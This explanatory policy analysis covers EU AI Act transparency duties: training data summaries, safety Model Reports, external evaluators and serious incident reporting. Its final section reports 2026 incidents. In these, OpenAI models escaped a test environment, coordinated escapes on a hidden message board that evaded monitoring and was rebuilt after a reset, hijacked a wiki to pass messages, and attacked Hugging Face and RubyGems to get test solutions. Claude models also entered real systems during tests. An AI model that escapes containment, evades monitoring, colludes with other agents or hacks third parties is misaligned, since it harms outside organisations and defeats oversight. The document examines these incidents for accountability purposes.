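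They ended up with four summaries and a Microsoft document about its Phi-4 model. The document resembled the template but had a different title and didn't mention the duty to publish a summary. They assessed it because a reader searching for a summary would probably take it for one. Microsoft had released Phi-4 before August 2025, so it didn't have to publish a summary until August 2027.

To grade the documents, Blankvoort and colleagues turned the template into 242 checks, drawing on earlier research about the quality of technical documentation. One check covers whether the provider gave its name, and another whether it gave contact details. A document earns 1, 0.5 or 0 points on each check, multiplied by a weight for the check's importance. The transparency score combines clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, while the usefulness score combines accessibility and comprehension.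 The scoring leaves out checks that don't apply to a model but counts optional fields, so a provider can score higher by volunteering more information. One researcher scored each document and another verified the result.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness | Main faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) | Some irrelevant information |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) | No contact details for the company, no version number |
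| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) | A missing field on synthetic data, a web page that was hard to save |
| Bielik v3 11B | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) | Details of datasets left to outside papers |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) | Missing sections, sparse or irrelevant answers |

Even the good summaries lost points on basic facts. Apertus scored 100% for transparency in every section on data but only 75% on general information. Several developers also departed from the template's layout, which made their answers harder to compare. The Phi-4 document was much worse. Asked about training on public data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

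The grades are a reasonable guide to how well each developer filled in the template, but the percentages look more exact than they are. The researchers chose the weights using their own judgement and had not yet tested the framework with rightsholders. They describe the overall score as an average of the section scores, but Bielik's six usefulness scores average 83%, which would earn a B+ rather than the C+ it received. Apparently some sections count for more than others. A high grade also doesn't mean a developer's answers are true, since the researchers worked from the published documents and had no access to the training data.

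Some developers also had an easier task. Bria AI stated that it trained only on licensed content, about which the template requires very little. The teams behind Apertus and SmolLM3 apparently did no crawling of their own, so they didn't have to list domains. Their high grades show that a small team can complete most of the template, but not that anyone can complete the domain list, its most contentious field.

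### What the large developers have published

Many more summaries appeared around the start of enforcement. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 on 7 August 2026. By early December, the lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, contained 80, of which the lab had graded 64. MiniMax was the only Chinese developer with a summary in August, but by December ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent had published them too. Meta had also published summaries by then.

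| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | NVIDIA | B | C+ |
| Nova 2 Lite | Amazon | C+ | C+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | C | C |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

The 13 summaries graded B+ or higher for transparency came mostly from small or publicly funded European projects. None came from a developer in the table above.

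The biggest gap is in the list of domains. In August, the AI Accountability Lab reported that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. OpenAI's September summary for GPT-6 Astra gives only kinds of site, such as patent repositories and "region-specific portals". Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, mentions maths sites and document-sharing sites, and says the addresses include some ending in .com, .org and .net. Google refers to the educational, government, legal and research sectors, and Mistral uses similar categories. None of these descriptions meets the template's requirement to list domains by name.

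OpenAI names three of its own models that produced synthetic data for GPT-6 Astra, while Anthropic mentions only types of model, such as large language models. Anthropic discloses that some of its data came from "acquired physical texts", a source it may describe in a sentence under the template. Both companies cite Common Crawl, but neither identifies which dated releases it used.

Even the tick-box answers can be hard to compare. The template offers two answers to the question about licences from rightsholders. Anthropic chose "yes", while OpenAI added a third box, "Other", and explained that its partnerships may include access to archives. OpenAI ticked "no" when asked whether it had trained GPT-6 Astra on interactions with the model, but said in its next answer that it may have used conversations from ChatGPT and Codex, subject to users' settings. A ChatGPT user who read only the first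 answer could easily think that OpenAI had ruled out training on their conversations.

The AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5* (2026) scored OpenAI's summary for that model at 93% for transparency on synthetic data, 35% for transparency on private datasets, and 24% for usefulness on crawled data. The lab also objected to OpenAI's statement that its measures against illegal content "may include" certain filters, because the reader can't tell which of them OpenAI applied.

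The lab believes another 46 models need a summary but don't have one, including 14 from Google. It calls this analysis preliminary, and some of these models may not need their own summary. For example, it found a summary for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. If both came from the same large pre-training run, the Commission would treat them as one model, but outsiders don't know whether they did. The lab may also have missed some summaries, since OpenAI's were on a help page, separate from its model documentation. The Commission has asked more than 30 AI companies, including developers without a summary, about their compliance with copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

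### One website owner's search

Suppose the owner of a Slovenian hiking website wants to know whether OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on the site's route descriptions. According to OpenAI's summary, the training data included more than 10 trillion tokens of text, some of it from general web content in many languages. This makes it plausible that OpenAI used the site, but the owner can't tell from the summary whether it did.

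The site's owner can also search Common Crawl's public index and might find the site in some releases but not in others. Because OpenAI doesn't identify the releases it used or the pages it filtered out, the owner can learn only that the site could have been in the data.

The summary also names OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, so the owner can look for it in the website's access logs. OpenAI publishes the crawler's IP addresses, which helps to rule out other crawlers using its name. A match would prove that OpenAI had fetched the pages, though it might still have discarded them before training. Old visits may be impossible to trace, because OpenAI gives the collection period as roughly March 2013 to May 2026 and few small websites keep logs for that long. OpenAI does not explain why the period begins more than two years before its founding.

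The summary doesn't help the owner of a hiking website any further, because OpenAI did not supply the list of domains. The term "region-specific portal" may or may not cover the site. If OpenAI had supplied the list and the site was on it, the owner would know that its content was used, because the list covers only domains whose content the provider used for training. If the site was missing, the owner would still not know, because the list would omit 90% of the crawled domains and small sites are the most likely to fall below the cut-off.

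The owner then has to rely on OpenAI's cooperation. The owner can ask whether OpenAI used the site, and the Commission recommends that OpenAI answer. If the logs show that GPTBot ignored an opt-out in robots.txt, they are also good evidence for a complaint to the Code's contact point. If the visits came before the opt-out, there may be nothing to complain about. A new opt-out should keep GPTBot away, but it won't remove anything from a finished model.

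A novelist is worse off, because copies of a novel may be on websites the novelist doesn't control. The novelist can't check those sites' logs, and a domain list would show only that OpenAI had taken something from them.

### How much detail is enough

Disagreement over how detailed the summary should be began before the template was final. Slaughter and May's *How to train your GPAI model* described developers' growing reluctance to disclose training data and rightsholders' long campaign for more transparency. In France, a culture ministry task force proposed its own template in a report by CSPLA (2024), the country's advisory council on copyright.

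Rightsholders have a practical case for more detail, since they can't enforce their rights against a company without knowing that it used their work. The European Commission accepts that they need information for this purpose, but says a list of works would go beyond the "summary" that Article 53(1)(d) requires, which recital 107 describes as "generally comprehensive" instead of "technically detailed". That is a fair reading of the text. The Commission's alternative is for companies to answer rightsholders' requests for information, and its position would be more persuasive if companies had to do so.

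Developers object that their choice of data is a trade secret. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* quotes Mistral as saying it keeps its training datasets proprietary. The Commission responded by requiring less information about licensed and private data, where secrecy matters more, and by asking for broad ranges instead of exact sizes. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article in Tech Policy Press, argues that well-funded laboratories should be able to do what smaller developers have done. This answers complaints about workload better than complaints about secrecy. A ranked list of domains could show competitors which sources a developer values, and it could help people who want to sue. The best-graded small projects didn't have to publish such a list.

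Answering individual requests would reveal much less than publishing the list. To keep competitors from reconstructing the list by asking about thousands of sites, a provider could answer only people who prove that they control the domain. Anthropic already does something similar by requiring website owners to send questions about its crawlers from an email address that includes the domain concerned.

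The Commission presents the template as a careful balance between these interests, but critics object to it for different reasons. In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, Open Future credits the Commission with adopting its proposed data categories but complains that the Commission replaced precise figures with broad ranges. Blankvoort and colleagues would prefer a central portal for all summaries and more structured questions, because free text leads developers to answer in different ways. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, doubts that disclosing what datasets contain can create accountability while the practices and reasoning behind them remain hidden.

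Addressing some of these criticisms would require a new template or even a new law, but the AI Office can act on the missing domain names under the existing rules. To enforce that requirement, it only has to check whether the field contains a list of websites, without ruling on copyright or examining any training data.

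## Safety reports on the most capable models

It is much harder to tell whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, or whether it behaves well only when it detects a test, than to see whether a training content summary lacks a list of websites. Article 55 requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to investigate such dangers itself. Signatories of the Code's Safety and Security chapter report the results to the AI Office in full but only have to publish a summary. Each company also chooses its own tests and thresholds, so two companies can honestly reach different conclusions about equally dangerous models.

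### From three duties to two documents

Article 55(1) briefly sets out the duties to evaluate a model, reduce its systemic risks and protect it against cyberattacks. In Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, point (a) requires evaluations to use standardised, state-of-the-art methods and include adversarial testing. Point (b) covers risks from a model's development, release and use, and point (d) requires protection for the model's physical infrastructure as well as the model itself.

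The Act does not specify how much risk is acceptable. Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, each company sets its own limits in a company-wide Safety and Security Framework and then applies them to a particular model in a Model Report. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* compares the Framework to the safety policies large developers already had, and the Model Report to the model cards they publish.

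Every signatory must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other risks. For each of the four, the company defines measurable tiers based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached.

For cyberattacks, a company might set the first tier at a model that can help a beginner exploit known weaknesses, and the second at one that can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-defended systems without human help. Its framework would describe the safeguards needed at each tier. If its best model had reached only the first tier, the company would also include an estimate of when a future model might reach the second.

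The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for flawed tests and for safeguards that people get around. If it isn't, the company must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going ahead. The company doesn't need the AI Office's approval for its decision.

A company must finalise its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model with systemic risk, and at least two weeks before releasing the model. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. It must reassess the framework at least once a year after release and record any changes in a log.

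### What a Model Report contains

| Part | What the AI Office receives | What the public summary must cover |
|---|---|---|
| Description | How the company built the model, what it can do, how people use it and what rules it should follow, including the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) | Nothing specific |
| Reasons for release | Why the risks are acceptable, what would undermine that argument and whether outsiders influenced the decision | Nothing specific |
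| Risk assessment | Risk estimates with and without safeguards, all relevant test results, the methods and random samples | The results, at a high level |
| Safeguards | Safety and security measures, and the limitations of the safety measures | The measures, at a high level |
| Future development | Plans for the next six months and how later versions may differ | Nothing specific |
| Outside reviews | Available reports from external evaluators and security reviewers, or the reasons for having no evaluator | Nothing specific |
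| Wider changes | Advances that could change systemic risk, such as a much more efficient architecture | Nothing specific |

An official who doubts a result could find the samples the most useful part. The company must supply at least five random inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. Suppose a model completes only 4 of 40 hacking tasks, and the company concludes it is poor at hacking. The samples might show the model kept failing because a tool in the test was broken. The low score would then be weak evidence of what the model could do with working tools.

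The Model Report is due by the day the company places the model on the EU market. The company may redact only what national security law requires it to. Small and medium-sized companies can give less detail.

If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can send the report up to 15 business days late. It must provide an interim report without delay, but this need only give the reasons for release and any wider changes in systemic risk. For a model released on Monday 1 February 2027, the full report could arrive on 22 February, so the public could have been using the model for three weeks before the AI Office saw the detailed test results.

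A company must update the report when it has good reason to think that its argument for releasing the model no longer holds, for example because of a serious incident or a new tool that makes the model more capable. If the company deliberately changes the model in a way that requires an update to the report, it must finish that update before it releases the change. For other updates, the deadline is only "a reasonable amount of time".

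A company must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip an update if the model hasn't changed in relevant ways, if a more capable model will replace it within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer". To use this last exception, the company must show that the model poses no more risk than a suitable model it has already assessed.

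Signatories have to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. They don't have to publish a summary for a similarly safe or safer model. The chapter sets no deadline for publication, so a researcher who finds no summary can't tell whether it is late or the company thinks it unnecessary.

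### System cards

Many developers release a system card or model card with a new model, describing its tests and safeguards. The AI Act does not require one, and each developer chooses the contents. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) collects passages from companies' public documents that are relevant to each safety measure in the Code's third draft. The comparison shows which topics companies already wrote about, but a relevant passage may not contain everything a Model Report needs.

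OpenAI's July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 Sol gives the public test results, comparisons between versions and an outside evaluator's findings, all of which a Model Report to the AI Office must also contain. According to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, Apollo tested the model for strategic deception, sabotage and scheming, which means secretly pursuing a goal that conflicts with what the developer wants. Apollo compared the model with other recent OpenAI models and with pre-release versions.

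A full Model Report would also tell the AI Office the following, which OpenAI has no duty under the Code to publish:

- at least five random inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- the access and resources that OpenAI gave its own testers and any required external evaluators
- the conditions under which OpenAI would no longer consider the risks acceptable
- OpenAI's plans for developing the model over the next six months
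- the details of its security measures

Anthropic also publishes risk reports, in which it argues at length that the danger from its models is low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several of these reports with access to private material. For its review of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage Anthropic's work, METR (2026) received five passages Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

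*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report and illustrates how much a summary can hide. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from one of the private indicators that research was 1.97 times as fast, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

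The public statement fit Anthropic's best estimate, but it would also have fit an estimate of 1.3. The difference matters because a company that develops models much faster has less time to find their dangers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but said they had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

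### One risk, two thresholds

Companies also measure this risk in different ways. Future of Life Institute (2025) compared companies' safety frameworks with the Code's measures. It listed frameworks for five of the eight developers in its comparison, including version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Both of these documents have thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. Such a speedup could make models dangerous faster than safeguards improve.

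| | Anthropic, May 2025 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | The model can fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely | The model is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant |
| Upper threshold | AI advances as much in one year as in two average years between 2018 and 2024 | The model outperforms human research scientists, or helps produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months in a row |

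At the lower threshold, Anthropic asks whether a model can replace a person, while OpenAI asks how much the model helps a person. A model that writes excellent code but needs a researcher to check its work every hour might therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's.

The upper thresholds are numerical, but they measure different things. Anthropic uses "effective compute", which combines computation with improvements in how efficiently models learn from it. It estimated that effective compute grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, so two years' growth would be roughly 1,000-fold (35 × 35). OpenAI measures the time between generations of models. If AI progress became three times as fast, it would exceed Anthropic's factor of 2 but not OpenAI's factor of 5. This comparison is rough because OpenAI's baseline is 2024 alone, and it is unclear how much better a model must be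 to count as a new generation.

The two companies' wording on biological weapons is much closer. Both thresholds concern a model that gives significant help to people with only basic technical training. But OpenAI measures that help against the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold also covers nuclear and radiological weapons, and help with using a weapon as well as making one.

Reports wouldn't be comparable even if companies used identical thresholds, because the Code lets them choose their own tests. One company could ask a model questions about virology. Another could give laboratory tasks to two groups of beginners, only one of which has the model's help, and compare their results. A high score on the first test would show that the model knows a lot about virology, but not whether a beginner could use that knowledge, which the second test measures.

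Companies can also express risk estimates in different ways. A company can call a risk "moderate", place it in a grid of likelihood and severity, or give a probability and a range of damage in euros. An official who receives "moderate" from one company and "a 1–2% chance of €1–5 billion in damage" from another can't rank the two risks.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) gives developers a common outline, based mainly on the Code, with headings for what Model Reports contain and how they are updated. If developers used it, information would be easier to find, but their answers under each heading could still differ. The Code's change logs may be more useful for comparing one company's reports over time. If a company raises a threshold just before one of its models would have crossed it, the log should show the change and the reason.

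### What the Code requires of outside evaluators

The Code requires independent external evaluators at two stages. Before release, the company must have them help test the model, unless the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" or the company searched early and found nobody suitable. The company must explain in the Model Report why it chose its evaluators or why it had none.

After release, the company must give enough independent evaluators free access to the version of its model on the market that is most capable in relation to the risk concerned. The evaluators must also get access to the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering, and to a version with as few safeguards as possible. They need this last version because a model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to carry it out. Similarly safe or safer models are exempt from this requirement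 too.

The company must publish criteria for choosing these evaluators and can't train models on their tests without permission. It also can't retaliate against them for publishing their findings, as long as they follow rules on matters such as user data and public safety. It can delay publication by up to 30 business days after learning of the findings, or longer in exceptional cases, such as when publication would substantially increase the risk.

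These rules focus on the model rather than the company's day-to-day work. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that testing a nearly finished model can miss dangers that arise earlier, when a company uses the model internally. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors all its AI agents. In addition, models may recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo believes a test of the final model could not have caught an incident in which OpenAI's AI systems attacked the platform Hugging Face.

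### METR's access at Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a team from METR what it calls "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment, workspace and internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish all safety-relevant information because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Anthropic wants evaluators to examine this information and publish their conclusions.

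*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can no longer veto these publications. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under earlier terms that allowed Anthropic to block it or redact any part of it. They report that Anthropic did neither, and that they made only minor changes after its feedback.

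Anthropic can still require redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

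METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and state whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know that much of the argument is missing, but they can't judge whether the missing evidence supports METR's conclusions. METR noted that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### OpenAI's four assessors

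On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research describes its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce describes its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

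| Assessor | Task | Particular terms for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months investigating whether models undermine human control and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports; OpenAI can't demand redactions just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Goodfire | Analyses what happens inside models during training | Publishes findings as the work progresses, but OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
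| METR | Looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and plans to test its monitoring | OpenAI's general terms |
| Transluce | Spends six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception | One report, with nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Apollo can't publish something it learned only from talking to an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it also gives the company some control over the evidence that may be hardest to find in documents.

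Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce can request more access and will report which requests OpenAI refuses. It can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings. The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious limitation because it covers the stage of development that Apollo considers especially dangerous.

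NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports criticism that these terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance. Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

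The AI Office may not see the evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI redact. A signatory must include available reports from required external evaluators in its Model Report, but only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. A company could therefore submit its own report without redactions and attach an evaluator's report with large parts missing. Future agreements could avoid this by letting evaluators send the complete version to the AI Office, which must keep it confidential under Article 78.

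### Self-assessment and verification

In November 2026, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain called on EU leaders in an open letter to fully enforce the rules for advanced AI (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Two Members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. The signatories argue that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims, such as those about compute and evaluation results, and the Commission to follow up its requests for information with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary.

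The case for verification is strongest when the provider has a reason to be optimistic. A company that finds an unacceptable risk may have to delay a valuable product while competitors release theirs. The company also chooses the tests and can stop testing once it gets a reassuring result, so its report can be too optimistic even if nobody lies.

Relying on providers' own assessments has advantages. A provider knows how it trained the model, can test it at every stage and already employs specialists whom a regulator would struggle to hire. If officials repeated every test before release, they would need much more staff and computing power, and more people would handle dangerous information. Official approval could also weaken the provider's sense of responsibility, because the provider could blame the regulator for anything they both missed.

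METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with that conclusion but found the evidence in the report inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with imprecise questions and had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

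METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Anthropic's judgement about the risk was apparently sound, but a regulator who read only the report would have had little reason to trust it. An outsider with the original data can quickly find mistakes like the error in counting the survey answers.

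However, Anthropic chose to invite that review, and METR agreed that the model's risk was low. The review provides little evidence of how a company would behave if its best model were close to an unacceptable risk and an outside review could delay the release. Such a company might also prefer a less critical reviewer. The Code requires evaluators to be qualified and independent, but it lets the company choose them.

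The letter's proposal is compatible with self-assessment, because the EU could check selected claims without writing the reports itself. The AI Office could fairly easily compare a compute figure with the provider's records, ask for more samples from a surprising test, or rerun the test. The Commission also has the power to evaluate models itself. Claims about how fast a company is improving its models would be much harder to check, because the evidence is spread across its experiments, code and employees' experience, and testing the released model would reveal very little of it.

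## Serious incident reports and the first information requests

A Model Report covers harm that might happen, and the company that tested the model holds most of the evidence. Once a model has caused harm, the victim has evidence too. In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computer systems during tests. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies by October. It was unclear how much the law had required the companies to report.

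### What counts as a serious incident

Under Article 55(1)(c), the provider of a model with systemic risk must keep track of serious incidents, document them and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. Where appropriate, it must also inform national authorities. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

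- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A patient's death caused by a medical chatbot's advice clearly counts as a serious incident. A cyberattack is harder to classify because the list of harms doesn't mention cyberattacks. If a model breaks into a company's servers, looks around and leaves, it may not have seriously harmed any property. If it copies customers' personal data, the third harm is more likely to apply, since data protection is a fundamental right in the EU.

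The Code of Practice gives signatories five days to report a serious cyberattack. But its glossary gives precedence to the Act's definitions, so a signatory could argue that an attack that causes none of the four harms is not a serious incident. The law firm Latham & Watkins lists the reporting criteria among the questions the Code leaves unanswered.

The Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents covers a different duty, the Article 73 requirement to report incidents involving high-risk AI systems. The European Commission (2025) states in the draft that the guidance does not deal with Article 55.

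### Deadlines and contents

The Code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), replaces "without undue delay" with deadlines that depend on the harm.

| What the model led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's parameters | 5 days |
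| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The deadlines run from when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved. It can't wait for proof that the model caused the harm, because a reasonable suspicion is enough. As elsewhere, the Code allows an exception for "exceptional circumstances", which it doesn't define.

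The initial report gives the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, the company's response and any action it recommends to the authorities. The final report adds an analysis of the root cause, covering the model's inputs and outputs and any safeguards that failed. It also describes any related pattern the company has noticed while monitoring the model. If the company doesn't yet know something, it has to say so in the report.

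Suppose a company learns on 1 March that its model has broken into a hospital's records. Its initial report is due by 6 March. While the incident is unresolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks, so the next two are due by 3 April and 1 May if it uses all the time allowed. If it resolves the incident on 20 May, the final report is due by 19 July. The AI Office might not receive the full root-cause analysis until 140 days after the company learned of the incident, although the updates should include what the company has found so far. The company also decides when an incident is resolved. Under the Code, this means it has taken measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the risk.

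A company can cover several similar incidents in one report if it meets the deadlines for the first. This saves work, but it makes the number of reports a poor measure of the number of incidents.

The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Near misses have no reporting deadline of their own, but they can appear in the final report on a related incident. The web edition of the Code by Zacherl (2025), *Code of Practice*, shows that a company may also have to update its Model Report after a near miss. The AI Office should eventually learn of a near miss through such an update, but only if the near miss undermines the company's case that the risks are acceptable.

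Signatories must also check police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases for incidents they may have caused unknowingly. They must tell users and downstream providers how to report incidents to the signatory or the authorities.

The Commission published a standard form for serious incident reports on 4 November 2025, with fields that follow the Code's list, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The law firm act legal says in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, and that one would expect a field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. Giving every provider the same headings is a start, but most of the Code's items require a description, and two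 companies can describe the same kind of break-in so differently that an official can't compare the reports.

### What happened in 2026

On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that it had detected and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent. It had reported the attack to the police without knowing who was responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI said its own models had carried out the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that the agent had carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend.

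OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking skills in a closed environment with limited internet access. The models escaped and broke into Hugging Face to get the solutions to the test. *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026), a machine-written entry in the OECD's incident database, lists four other platforms as victims and mentions disruption and stolen data.

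OpenAI staff gave a longer account at a security conference on 5 August. In Küsters's retelling in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, several copies of the model had been sharing ways out of the test environment on an improvised message board inside OpenAI's systems. OpenAI's monitoring missed this for about two months, until an unrelated outage exposed it. OpenAI reset the board, but a model still running rebuilt it within two days, and the sharing eventually led to the attack on Hugging Face. On this account, OpenAI knew that its models were escaping before they reached Hugging Face. That looks like a near miss, and the Code set no deadline for reporting it to anyone.

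Then, between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In its September assessment, Anthropic found that the models had ignored signs that their surroundings were real, but found no attempt to hide what they had done.

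In the third case, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months in the spring and wrote roughly 18,000 posts, using the site to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. Two days later, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier wouldn't say when, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

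On 11 September, researchers published evidence that in May OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a library of software packages. A Commission spokesperson said the AI Office was in contact with OpenAI about the attack but had received no formal report, as Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that month.

### Which of these the companies had to report

| Incident | Report to the AI Office | Harm listed in the Act |
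|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face and other platforms | OpenAI notified the EU | Plausible, if the stolen data or the disruption was serious |
| Anthropic's test intrusions | None publicly confirmed | Unclear |
| German wiki | OpenAI filed one, date withheld | None demonstrated |
| RubyGems | None, as of September | Unclear |

The case for reporting is strongest for the Hugging Face incident. It was a cyberattack on a company's live systems, so the Code's five-day limit applies if the incident was serious. OpenAI knew of its models' involvement by 21 July at the latest, so the deadline would have been no later than 26 July. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the hack under the AI Act, but the notification date does not appear to be public.

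The wiki shows the opposite problem. Nobody has demonstrated any measurable harm, and TNW points out that there is no obvious deadline for reporting a model's misbehaviour when it has no concrete consequence. OpenAI reported it anyway. If the takeover did count as a serious incident, the report may have been late. Reuters found that OpenAI's leaders knew about the wiki weeks before the company confirmed it. If "weeks" meant only two, the leaders knew by 22 August, and the Code's deadlines would have fallen on 27 August for a cybersecurity breach and 6 September for harm to property. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met these deadlines because the Commission has withheld the report's date. A report sent in mid-August would have met both, but one sent on 7 September would have missed both.

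Oddly, OpenAI reported the wiki, where the harm is hardest to see, and not RubyGems, which its agents attacked. It may have had good reasons, such as judging the damage at RubyGems too slight, and Euractiv notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be. But without a published threshold, a company can judge seriousness differently from one month to the next, and outsiders have no basis for calling it inconsistent.

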